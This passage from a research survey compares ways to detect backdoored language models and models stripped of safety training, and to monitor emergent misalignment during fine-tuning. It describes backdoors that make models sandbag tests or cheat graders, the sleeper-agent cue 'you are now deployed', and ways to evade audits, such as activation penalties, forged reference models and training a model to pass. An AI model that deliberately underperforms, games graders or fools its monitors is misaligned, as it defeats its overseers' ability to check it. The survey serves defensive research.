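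These results are less promising for backdoors than the 91% suggests, because none of the 33 models had a trigger and each had a change that ran through all its training data. When an attacker poisons 10% of the examples, as in most of the *ToxScreen* models, there are nine other examples for each poisoned one, a much higher ratio than any in the study. Ordinary fine-tuning examples may dilute the signal less than random web text does, however. A readable trace also doesn't show bad intent, since a company that fine-tuned a model on its own recipes would probably leave one too.

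### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, and all of them appear in a simple subtraction. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove these changes by training the reference to imitate the suspect. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model, store its activations, and adjust the reference model's weights to minimise

loss = average over prompts of Σ_l |h_ref − h_sus|² / |h_sus|²

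where h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at layer l. Dividing by the squared length of the suspect's activation stops the last layers, where activations are longest, from dominating the sum. The prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary habits but gets no practice in its hidden behaviour. The method then scores any new prompt x by how much the models still disagree at its last token:

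score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x)))

The researchers asked a language model to write 518 groups of ten prompts on common user topics, without telling it that any of the models had hidden behaviours. They added a few groups close to the triggers, similar to those they would expect in any large collection. Each group's z-score is how many standard deviations its average score is above the average for ordinary prompts.

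The researchers tested twelve suspect models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, including four backdoored models of their own and eight models from third parties. The table gives z-scores for held-out prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect model | Trigger or hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
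| Qwen2.5 | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | Racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | A government employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 | Sleeper agent with a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 2 | Secret string (Trojan 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 | Secret string (Trojan 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
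| Gemma 2 | Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek | Censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A checker who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute the trigger column, so the scores for prompts that resemble the trigger matter more in practice. For the sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest among the 518 groups, although none of them made the model misbehave. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about 6. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post that presents the method, suggests that a precise backdoor needs computation to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, even when the model then behaves normally, and that the reference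 model never learned this computation.

The training data may also have contributed. About half of the backdoor-related examples for the four Qwen2.5 models were near misses with normal answers, so the researchers had trained those models on the region that later stood out. But near misses for the racism and distress triggers barely stood out. A z-score of 3 is unremarkable in a list of 518 values, since the highest of that many draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.

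No input comes meaningfully close to a secret string without matching it. In the two competition models, the highest-ranking groups were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, threats and similar harms. This correctly suggests that someone had interfered with refusals, but it doesn't show how. The reference in these tests was Llama 2's official chat model, a sibling of the suspects. It has its own way of refusing, so some disagreement on harmful requests would appear even without tampering.

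The censorship results were weaker. In DeepSeek, sensitive political prompts did not stand out clearly, and none of the ten highest-ranking groups was relevant. In Qwen2.5, the political group ranked first by one version of the score. The researchers did not find this effect when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so it seems specific to Qwen's post-training. They do not claim that Qwen's developers intended it.

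The OLMo result has a different weakness. The model's additional training consisted almost entirely of automatically graded tasks, so a high score for prompts about grading may reflect those tasks rather than a disposition to cheat.

### An attacker who expects the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving the activations away from the original model's. When the mildest penalty covered both near misses and ordinary prompts, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

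The researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour may be too optimistic. A backdoor that works half the time could still be useful, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss one ranked 31st. The ghost backdoors of Hughes and colleagues, which used a similar penalty, changed a model's tone on about 68% of triggered prompts. However, their penalty covered only the first half of the layers, while the matching score adds up disagreement across all of them. No one seems to have tested activation matching on a ghost backdoor, which would be informative.

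### Combining it with Microsoft's scanner

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on a backdoored model leaking memorised training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this first step on their Harry Potter model by generating 512 texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. Their own method ranked this question second among the 512 texts, with a z-score of 7.4. The first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

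The methods could therefore work together, with the scanner supplying candidate prompts and activation matching ranking them. The experiment is weak evidence about which method is better. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers, and an obsession with Harry Potter can be expressed in many ways. Also, only one of the 512 texts was useful, and by chance another batch might contain none.

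### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

A checker can try to separate the differences between two models into parts, ideally with the backdoor as one of them. Kumar compared two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder concatenates the activations of both models and learns features of the combined vector. The alternative subtracts one model's activations from the other's and learns features of the difference.

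The test case was a small version of the sleeper-agent experiment. The fine-tuned model writes safe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code open to a common attack when it gives the year as 2024. Kumar ran 2,500 samples through both models, of which 500 contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest. Each feature then received an isolation score:

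isolation score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false-positive rate)

where P is the share of active samples that contain the trigger and R is the share of triggered samples that are active.

At layer 18, the best feature of the difference scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after adapter training and 0.00 after full fine-tuning. The crosscoder's best result at any of the four layers tested was 0.235, at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. The highest possible score is 0.40 because, as the paper notes, the threshold limits each feature to 125 active samples. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 samples that do, so P is 1 and R is 0.25. The difference features scored nearly the same across layers, training methods and dictionary sizes, but this limit could hide differences between those choices.

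The crosscoder's failure at layer 18 is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 features is well below chance. Perhaps most of the features were inactive, or something went wrong in training. Kumar acknowledges that this kind of crosscoder has known flaws and that a newer version might narrow the gap.

The experiment shows that subtraction can isolate a triggered state in a single feature. Kumar selected that feature using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger, so the experiment does not provide a way to find it without such labels. The conditions were also favourable, since 40% of the training examples were poisoned and 20% of the test samples contained the trigger.

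### The choice of reference and the kind of answer

All of these methods need a trusted model related to the suspect model, though not always closely. WeightWatch subtracts one model's weights from the other's, so their coordinates must match. An attacker could make the subtraction meaningless by reordering the suspect model's internal coordinates, which wouldn't change its behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference would then be suspiciously large, so the reordering would at least be noticeable.

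Average activation differences can still be useful when the reference model is less closely related to the suspect model. Minder and colleagues compared ten of their false-fact models with the original base model instead of the chat model from which those models were fine-tuned. The differences then also reflected all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as it had with the chat model.

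Activation matching can also use a reference model from another family. Haselhorst and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate two of their backdoored Qwen models, adding a layer to convert between activations of different widths. The trigger's z-score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 in one model and from 7.7 to 4.0 in the other. For the second, the ten highest-ranking groups no longer included a relevant one. A distant reference is less likely to share a backdoor planted during pre-training, which a close relative might have inherited, but it makes the method much less sensitive.

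| Method | Usual reference | What it returns | Text the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | The model before fine-tuning | Suspicious inputs, or subjects in an audit | Text with the trigger |
| Average activation differences | The chat or base version | The subject of the fine-tuning | Any text |
| Activation matching | A public model, preferably from the same family | A ranking of prompts | Text close to the trigger |
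| Autoencoder on differences | The model before fine-tuning | A feature that may track the trigger | Labelled text with the trigger |

None of these methods classifies a whole model as clean or compromised. Every fine-tune, even a harmless one, has top singular vectors, an average difference from its original model and a group of prompts that ranks first. To use any of these as an alarm, a checker would need to know how large it usually is in clean fine-tunes. Haselhorst and colleagues did check that each model's ranking favoured its own trigger over those of the other suspects, but all twelve suspects had a behaviour to find. WeightWatch's false-positive rates measure the share of prompts wrongly flagged, not the share of models. Hurtado's audit for abliteration can classify whole models because it looks for one known kind of change.

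## Tests on models whose safety training was removed

Removed safety training is easier to detect than a backdoor. A model without its safety training complies with almost any harmful request, so a checker can provoke the changed behaviour without searching for a trigger. The checker also knows what to measure inside the model, because refusal depends largely on one direction in activation space.

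Models whose safety training has been removed are common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 originals on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models made by other users. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when an automated tool made removing safety training much easier. After that, about 338 appeared each month.

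### The separation between harmful and harmless prompts

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner that uses 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a similar form but a different purpose, such as hacking into someone's bank account and opening one's own. The scanner records the last token's activation for every prompt, takes the difference between the two group averages as a direction, and computes

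separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / s

where the μs are the groups' average positions along that direction and s is the standard deviation within the groups. A separation of 4 means that the averages are four standard deviations apart. The scanner tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

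The first check needs no reference model, so it tests whether a model looks unusual by itself. The second check compares the model with a stored record of the original. A model passes only if the cosine between the two models' directions exceeds 0.8 and its separation is within 20% of the original's.

Messenger tested 14 models and also measured how often each one complied with 20 harmful requests. The table shows eight of them.

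| Model | Safety training | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Intact | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | Edited out | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | Overridden by fine-tuning | 5.45 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, from Llama 3.1 8B | Left out | 1.38 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | None yet | 0.69 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Intact | 4.66 | 5% |
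| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | Edited out | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Official release | 1.39 | 95% |

To estimate the scanner's accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models, classified the remaining one as pass, warning or critical, and repeated this for every model. The scanner got 10 of the 14 right (71%), while always choosing "pass" would have been right half the time. With only 14 models, the true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. One of the four errors was the official Mistral model, which the scanner rated critical. That model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, so "critical" was arguably the correct label.

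The 20 requests did better than the scanner on the same models. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models complied at most 57% of the time, and all seven of the others complied at least 75% of the time, so a threshold between those values would misclassify only Mistral. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes this test look better than it should. The test was slower than a scan, but it still took only two or three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds. The scanner would be more useful on a model that someone had trained to refuse well-known test prompts.

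Sixteen pairs are also too few for a precise measurement. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for separation had a median width of 3.4, about as large as the passing threshold. Messenger warns that the reported values tend to be too high, because the scanner measures separation on the same prompts it uses to fit the direction. However, the values for the two base models in the study fall below their intervals, so the error is not always upward.

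### Three edits with different traces

The abliterated Llama is the clearest success. Its separation at layer 13, where the original model's was largest, was 2.42, down from 5.67 in the original. (The table gives 3.33 because the scanner chose a different layer for the edited model.) The direction also changed, with a cosine to the original of 0.55 at layer 13 and 0.30 at layer 21. Rounding the original Llama's weights to 4 bits lowered the separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, so compression would not hide a change of this size.

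The abliterated Gemma complied with every harmful request, but its separation was almost the same as the original's at every layer. The abliterated model's creator had used a different procedure because the standard edit worked poorly on Gemma's architecture. The cosine between the two models' refusal directions averaged about 0.84 and never fell below 0.70.

Messenger counts this model as a success for the second check, but the result depends on the layer. At layer 33, where the original Gemma's separation was largest, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation fell by 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01. Both values are within the limits, so the model would pass the check there. It fails only at layers where the direction turned further, so anyone checking every layer needs to know how much harmless fine-tuning turns the direction at each layer.

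Neither check detected DarkIdol. Its separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer tested, and its refusal direction was largely intact. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but no longer acts on the distinction. Its training method is not public. Messenger suggests that the change may be in the last layers or in how the model chooses its output, which a scan of the middle layers would miss. The scanner measured the right concept with the right kind of prompts and still missed the change, so a global statistic computed from the same activations would be even less likely to detect it.

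### The abliteration audit

Hurtado adds a second signal from the weights. The trusted reference can be the original model or a close relative.

The first signal is a refusal gap. From 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the audit estimates the reference model's refusal direction at each layer in the middle third of the network. It then measures how far apart the two groups' average activations are along those directions, in both models, and divides:

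ρ = gap in the suspect model / gap in the reference model

If the groups are 12 units apart in the reference and 3 in the suspect, ρ is 0.25. A model with intact refusals should have a ρ near 1. Dividing by the reference's gap also makes ρ comparable between model families whose activations have different sizes.

The second signal is the top direction's share of the weight change, an idea taken from WeightWatch:

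E = σ_1² / Σσ²

The audit computes E for two matrices in each of the same layers and averages the results. In the simplest form of abliteration, the change to each matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has only one non-zero singular value and E is exactly 1. A change spread equally over 16 directions would have an E of 0.06. Computing E requires no information about refusal. E measures the anisotropy of the difference between two models, so it is close to the global statistics in the original hypothesis.

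Hurtado collected 273 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from a group of Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's output. One workstation could process only 71 of them in full. Hurtado used the 57 that complied with harmful requests as positive cases and excluded the 14 that still refused. The 37 negative cases were harmless fine-tunes and merges, which combine the weights of several models.

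The combined score is the sum of the signals, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with the sign of ρ reversed. The table compares this score with each signal alone and with Messenger's two checks. For the last two columns, Hurtado set the threshold using all families but one and tested it on the family left out.

| Measure | AUROC | Caught in an unseen family | False alarms in an unseen family |
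|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap, ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Top share of the weight change, E | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Messenger's check with a reference | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| Messenger's check without one | not given | 35% | 6% |

The combined score had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on unseen families. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad models caught and the share of harmless models passed. However, two of the families are versions of Qwen, so when one was left out, the other may still have helped to set the threshold.

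The measure that targets refusal did not clearly beat the one that ignores it. The top share had a higher AUROC than the gap, but their confidence intervals overlap (0.84 to 0.96 versus 0.75 to 0.92). The top share did well because the usual editing method leaves a concentrated change, but a loss of refusals need not leave one. Most of the gain came from combining the two measures, since they tend to fail on different models.

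The test in the last row is the only one that doesn't use a reference. It detected about a third of the uncensored models, which is much less encouraging than Messenger's own result on 14 models.

### The audit's failure map

The refusal gap misses edits that remove several directions at once, because it measures only one of them. It also misses some models that reason before they answer, because the decision to refuse often forms during the reasoning, after the last token of the prompt. The weight change was concentrated in both cases, so the combined score still caught them. The four uncensored models that the combined score missed were ordinary abliterations.

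The weight signal has the opposite weakness, because it responds to any concentrated change. Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction from one model. The top share was 1, but the refusal gap stayed at 0.99 of the reference value and the model still refused harmful requests. The weight signal was therefore a false alarm, while the gap correctly indicated that the refusals remained. Hurtado instead presents this as a case in which the weight signal makes up for a blind spot in the gap.

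At the chosen threshold, the combined score wrongly flagged 3 of 26 harmless fine-tunes (12%) and 2 of 9 merges (22%). Hurtado concludes that the false alarms are concentrated in merges, but with so few models the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also left out some harmless edits that would be even harder to classify. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, its refusals returned completely but the top share was still 1. The weight signal therefore cannot distinguish a model made safer from one made less safe. A collection with many models made safer in this way would probably produce more false alarms, unless the refusal gap offset them.

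An uploader can defeat the audit by naming another abliterated model as the original, so that the audit uses it as the reference. The weight change can then look ordinary and the refusal gap intact. This worked in both cases that Hurtado tried, without any training. The audit did still detect the edit when Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the pre-trained base instead of the instruction-tuned original, as an auditor might do by mistake, although the top share fell from 1 to 0.77. Because the audit is only as reliable as the proof of where the reference came from, Hurtado recommends using files signed by the original publisher.

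An owner who knows how the audit works can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts while both signals looked harmless, and it scored 0.58 on general exam questions, compared with 0.59 for the original. In six Qwen models that lost their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning rather than training to pass the audit, the top share stayed high.

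### Small changes that matter and large ones that do not

Some defences try to keep a model safe by limiting how far fine-tuning can move its weights or activations. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that harmful behaviour returned even when the weights and activations had moved less than they do in ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. At one stage of training, the share of harmful answers rose steeply while the total distance from the original model hardly changed.

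This result undermines any alarm based on total change. A threshold low enough to catch these models would also flag most harmless fine-tunes, and a score that rises with total change would tend to rank the harmless models as more suspicious.

A harmless fine-tune can move a model's average activation farther than a harmful one does. Suppose the harmless fine-tune moves it by 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, a total distance of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, while the harmful one moves it by 4, entirely along the refusal direction. If the harmless shift is unrelated to refusal, typically only about 0.1 of it will lie along that direction, so the harmful shift is about 40 times as large there.

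The same pattern appears in public models. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures on 44 of them. The AUROC was 0.57 for the total size of the weight change, 0.47 for a test of whether a matrix's smallest singular value had collapsed, 0.94 for how concentrated the change was within each matrix, and 1.00 for how closely the changes in different matrices matched. The two better measures still require a trusted original model, because both are computed from the weight change.

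*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* shows that models can lose their refusals in quite different ways, which is another reason why total change is a poor guide. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by abliteration, fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. On two sets of prompts, all the resulting models scored about 4.6 to 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, while the original Qwen scored 1.0 and 1.6.

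Fine-tuning on harmful answers reduced the models' maths ability far more than abliteration or reinforcement learning did. The original Llama solved 84.6% of a set of school maths problems. The abliterated version solved 84.2% and the reinforcement-learning version 81.5%, but the version fine-tuned on harmful answers solved only 0.7%. Qwen's score fell from 71.3% to 69.4% after either abliteration or reinforcement learning, and to 9.1% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

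Kabir and Tiganj compared the models' activations with CKA and a related similarity measure, and tested whether restoring the original refusal direction would bring refusals back. They conclude that abliteration deletes a local feature, that reinforcement learning leaves the model's representation of safety mostly in place, and that harmful fine-tuning causes broad drift. A global measure should therefore change most after harmful fine-tuning, but scores on a maths test would also change most in that case.

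The reinforcement-learning models are probably the hardest to detect. They still identified harmful requests as violations of safety policy, and their harmfulness fell almost to its original level when a prompt first told them to reflect on safety standards. DarkIdol also retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A refusal gap might look normal in the reinforcement-learning models too, because the reward changed how they acted on that distinction.

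A few researchers report very large shifts in measures that do not target refusal. *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) describes a structural fingerprint meant to verify which model is running. In published models from two families, all with safety training removed, the fingerprint differed from the original model's by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the accepted limit. Coslett has patents pending. The claim is about identity, and a harmless fine-tune is also a different model from its original, so a mismatched fingerprint does not by itself show that anyone removed the refusals.

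### Low-dimensional changes and global statistics

Harmful training can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They tested it with ordinary questions about unrelated images. A second model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment (harmful or prejudiced behaviour), and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after it. On questions without images it was 41.2.

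The first ten principal components of the activations held 60% to 70% of the variance, which the researchers report as evidence that misalignment occupies few dimensions. But they computed these components from the fine-tuned model's activations, not from the difference between its activations and the original model's, so the figure describes everything the model represented on those prompts. Ordinary activations are also concentrated in a few directions, so the original model might have given a similar result.

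The share held by ten components stayed between 60% and 70% at every adapter rank the researchers tried, while the misalignment score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. This suggests that a global spectral statistic can barely change while behaviour gets much worse, although that range could hide a modest trend.

Another experiment in the study is better evidence that few dimensions are involved. Gulati and Raval averaged the activation difference between the fine-tuned and original models at one layer, then subtracted a multiple of that average as the fine-tuned model generated answers. Subtracting this single direction lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4, so part of the behaviour depended on it, but much of the behaviour remained.

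As with the deleted direction discussed earlier, a change confined to a few directions can leave effective rank nearly the same. Neither Hurtado nor Messenger measured effective rank, but Messenger's figures for the abliterated Llama allow a rough calculation. If half the prompts are harmful and each group has a variance of 1 along the refusal direction, the mixture formula gives a total variance along that direction of 1 + 5.67² / 4 = 9.04 before abliteration, when the separation between the groups is 5.67. Abliteration reduces the separation to 2.42 and the total variance to 2.46.

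The effect on the whole spectrum depends on the variance of the other directions. The table covers two hypothetical cases, each with 99 other directions. In the first, each of these has a variance of 1, and in the second, one has a variance of 891 and the rest have a variance of 1. The values for ordinary prompts are calculated as if the edit removed the refusal direction completely, which is the largest reduction possible.

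| Other directions | Prompts | Effective rank before | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance | Half harmful | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Equal variance | None harmful | 100 | 99 |
| One dominant | Half harmful | 2.28 | 2.21 |
| One dominant | None harmful | 2.19 | 2.18 |

On ordinary prompts, the effective rank falls by 1% or less, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation between harmless fine-tunes. Adding harmful prompts makes the change larger, but its sign again depends on the background. The effective rank rises by 10% in the even case and falls by 3% in the uneven one. The separation falls by 57% in both cases, and the checker could measure it from the same prompts.

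## Measurements taken while a model is being fine-tuned

The methods described so far mostly examine a finished model. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can also measure the model at intervals during training. A statistic could then give early warning by changing before bad behaviour is visible in the model's answers.

To test fairly whether a statistic gives early warning, researchers have to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, at short intervals. Checkpoints saved every 100 steps cannot reveal a warning that comes 50 steps early. Researchers also have to score the model's behaviour at each checkpoint to see whether the alarm goes off before the behaviour changes. They need control runs on harmless data because that training also changes a model's activations. Finally, they have to fix the alarm threshold in advance, since anyone who already knows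 which runs went wrong can choose a threshold that triggers early in those runs.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after finding that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The image model that Gulati and Raval trained on racist answers is another example. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that independently fine-tuned models have similar directions associated with misalignment, which gives researchers a reason to monitor particular directions.

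Ordinary behavioural tests already give fairly good warning if the developer runs them often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early enough avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. To be worth using, an internal measure would have to detect misalignment earlier than these tests or use less compute.

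### The trait-space monitor

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) test lead time most directly, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Their monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and paired every instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length one. They computed these directions once, from the model before fine-tuning.

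At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts and averages their last-token activations at one layer. It then computes

change in trait = (h_now − h_start) · d

where h_now and h_start are the average activations at the checkpoint and before fine-tuning. The seven changes, divided by the length of h_start, form a drift vector. This calculation uses only the movement of the average activation, which centred effective rank and intrinsic dimension ignore.

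Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained LoRA adapters on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless set with some harmful requests, and school maths, using three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The final checkpoints gave 48 drift vectors. One axis, mainly a loss of harmlessness and helpfulness, accounted for 78.6% of their variance. Part of this concentration would appear even with random drift, because the seven trait directions overlap. With random drift of the same size, the main axis accounted for 54.5% of the variance at the 95th percentile.

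The main axis alone does not separate harmful training from harmless training. In Llama and Gemma, training on school maths moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama runs also ended at nearly the same position on the axis, although one resulted in misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor therefore uses all seven numbers. For each model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict the current rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%, a threshold the researchers chose from the calibration runs.

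They tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other data sets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with monitors that use other measurements. For most of these alternatives, the table shows the prediction method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test.

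| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Top seven directions of drift in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Distance moved by the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
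| Size of the adapter's weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The random forest's miss rate depended on the choice of directions. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions. Results also depended on the prediction method. A different method applied to the same seven traits missed only 2.3% but flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints, and the calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest.

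The new data sets were also fairly close to the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor without bad medical advice and then tested it on that advice, it missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. A later check suggests that the monitor needs dangerous examples in its calibration data, though not always of the kind it is tested on. When calibrated with stories about reckless sport but without any harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68% without the sport stories.

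### Lead time over behavioural tests

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and the average lead was only 0.4 steps, with a median of zero. The best result was Llama's average lead of ten steps on risky financial advice.

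All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they were also the early warnings. None occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe. This is encouraging for a developer who mainly wants to know which runs to examine.

The random forest gave no earlier warning than the behavioural test, partly because of its design. It learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint, so even a perfect version would raise the alarm at the same time as the test. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later might do better, but Nghiem and colleagues did not report trying this.

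The behavioural test is also noisy. It consists of 72 questions, each asked once, so if the judge can score every answer, five must be misaligned to cross the 6% threshold. A model with a true rate of 10% would give fewer than five misaligned answers about one time in seven and count as safe. An alarm can therefore appear early because the behavioural test registered the crossing late. More questions would locate the crossing more precisely and could remove some of the alarm's apparent lead.

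The monitor takes little compute to run because it needs only one pass over 115 prompts, with no written answers and no second model to judge them. Calibration takes more work because it requires labelled training runs for each model.

### Harmless controls and other training settings

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor was just detecting fine-tuning. They trained each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. Reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and safe ones to at most 0.5%. In Llama, the harmless runs moved 72% as far along the seven directions as the harmful ones, so distance alone would have been a poor indicator of misalignment. The monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous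 checkpoints.

Longer training caused more false alarms. An alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints over 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, although the models stayed safe. Including the step number in the alarm almost eliminated these false alarms.

The original monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of adapters. In those runs, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, before or at the first checkpoint after training began, which left little time for a warning. When calibrated on the four smaller models, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When calibrated on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4%. The monitor never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when training started, because it measures change from the starting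 point. The researchers make no claims about deliberately hidden backdoors.

### Rotations in adapter weights

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that an adapter's weights sharply change direction during training at about the time the model becomes misaligned. This change would be a convenient warning sign because detecting it requires no prompts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saved the adapter every five steps and computed the cosine between the vectors from each checkpoint to the ones before and after it. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed.

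The cosine rose sharply around step 200 in the first round of training, but this did not match a change in behaviour. In later rounds it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient was no more reliable. However, the comparison is loose because Rao and colleagues scored behaviour at only some of the checkpoints, and they compare the turn in a model with a single small adapter to misalignment scores from a model with larger adapters throughout.

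In one experiment, a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and later harmful training no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. A monitor calibrated on unmatched data might therefore detect answer length rather than misalignment.

### Behaviour and concept directions during task training

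Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can also weaken safety. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. About half the changes from supervised fine-tuning were improvements.

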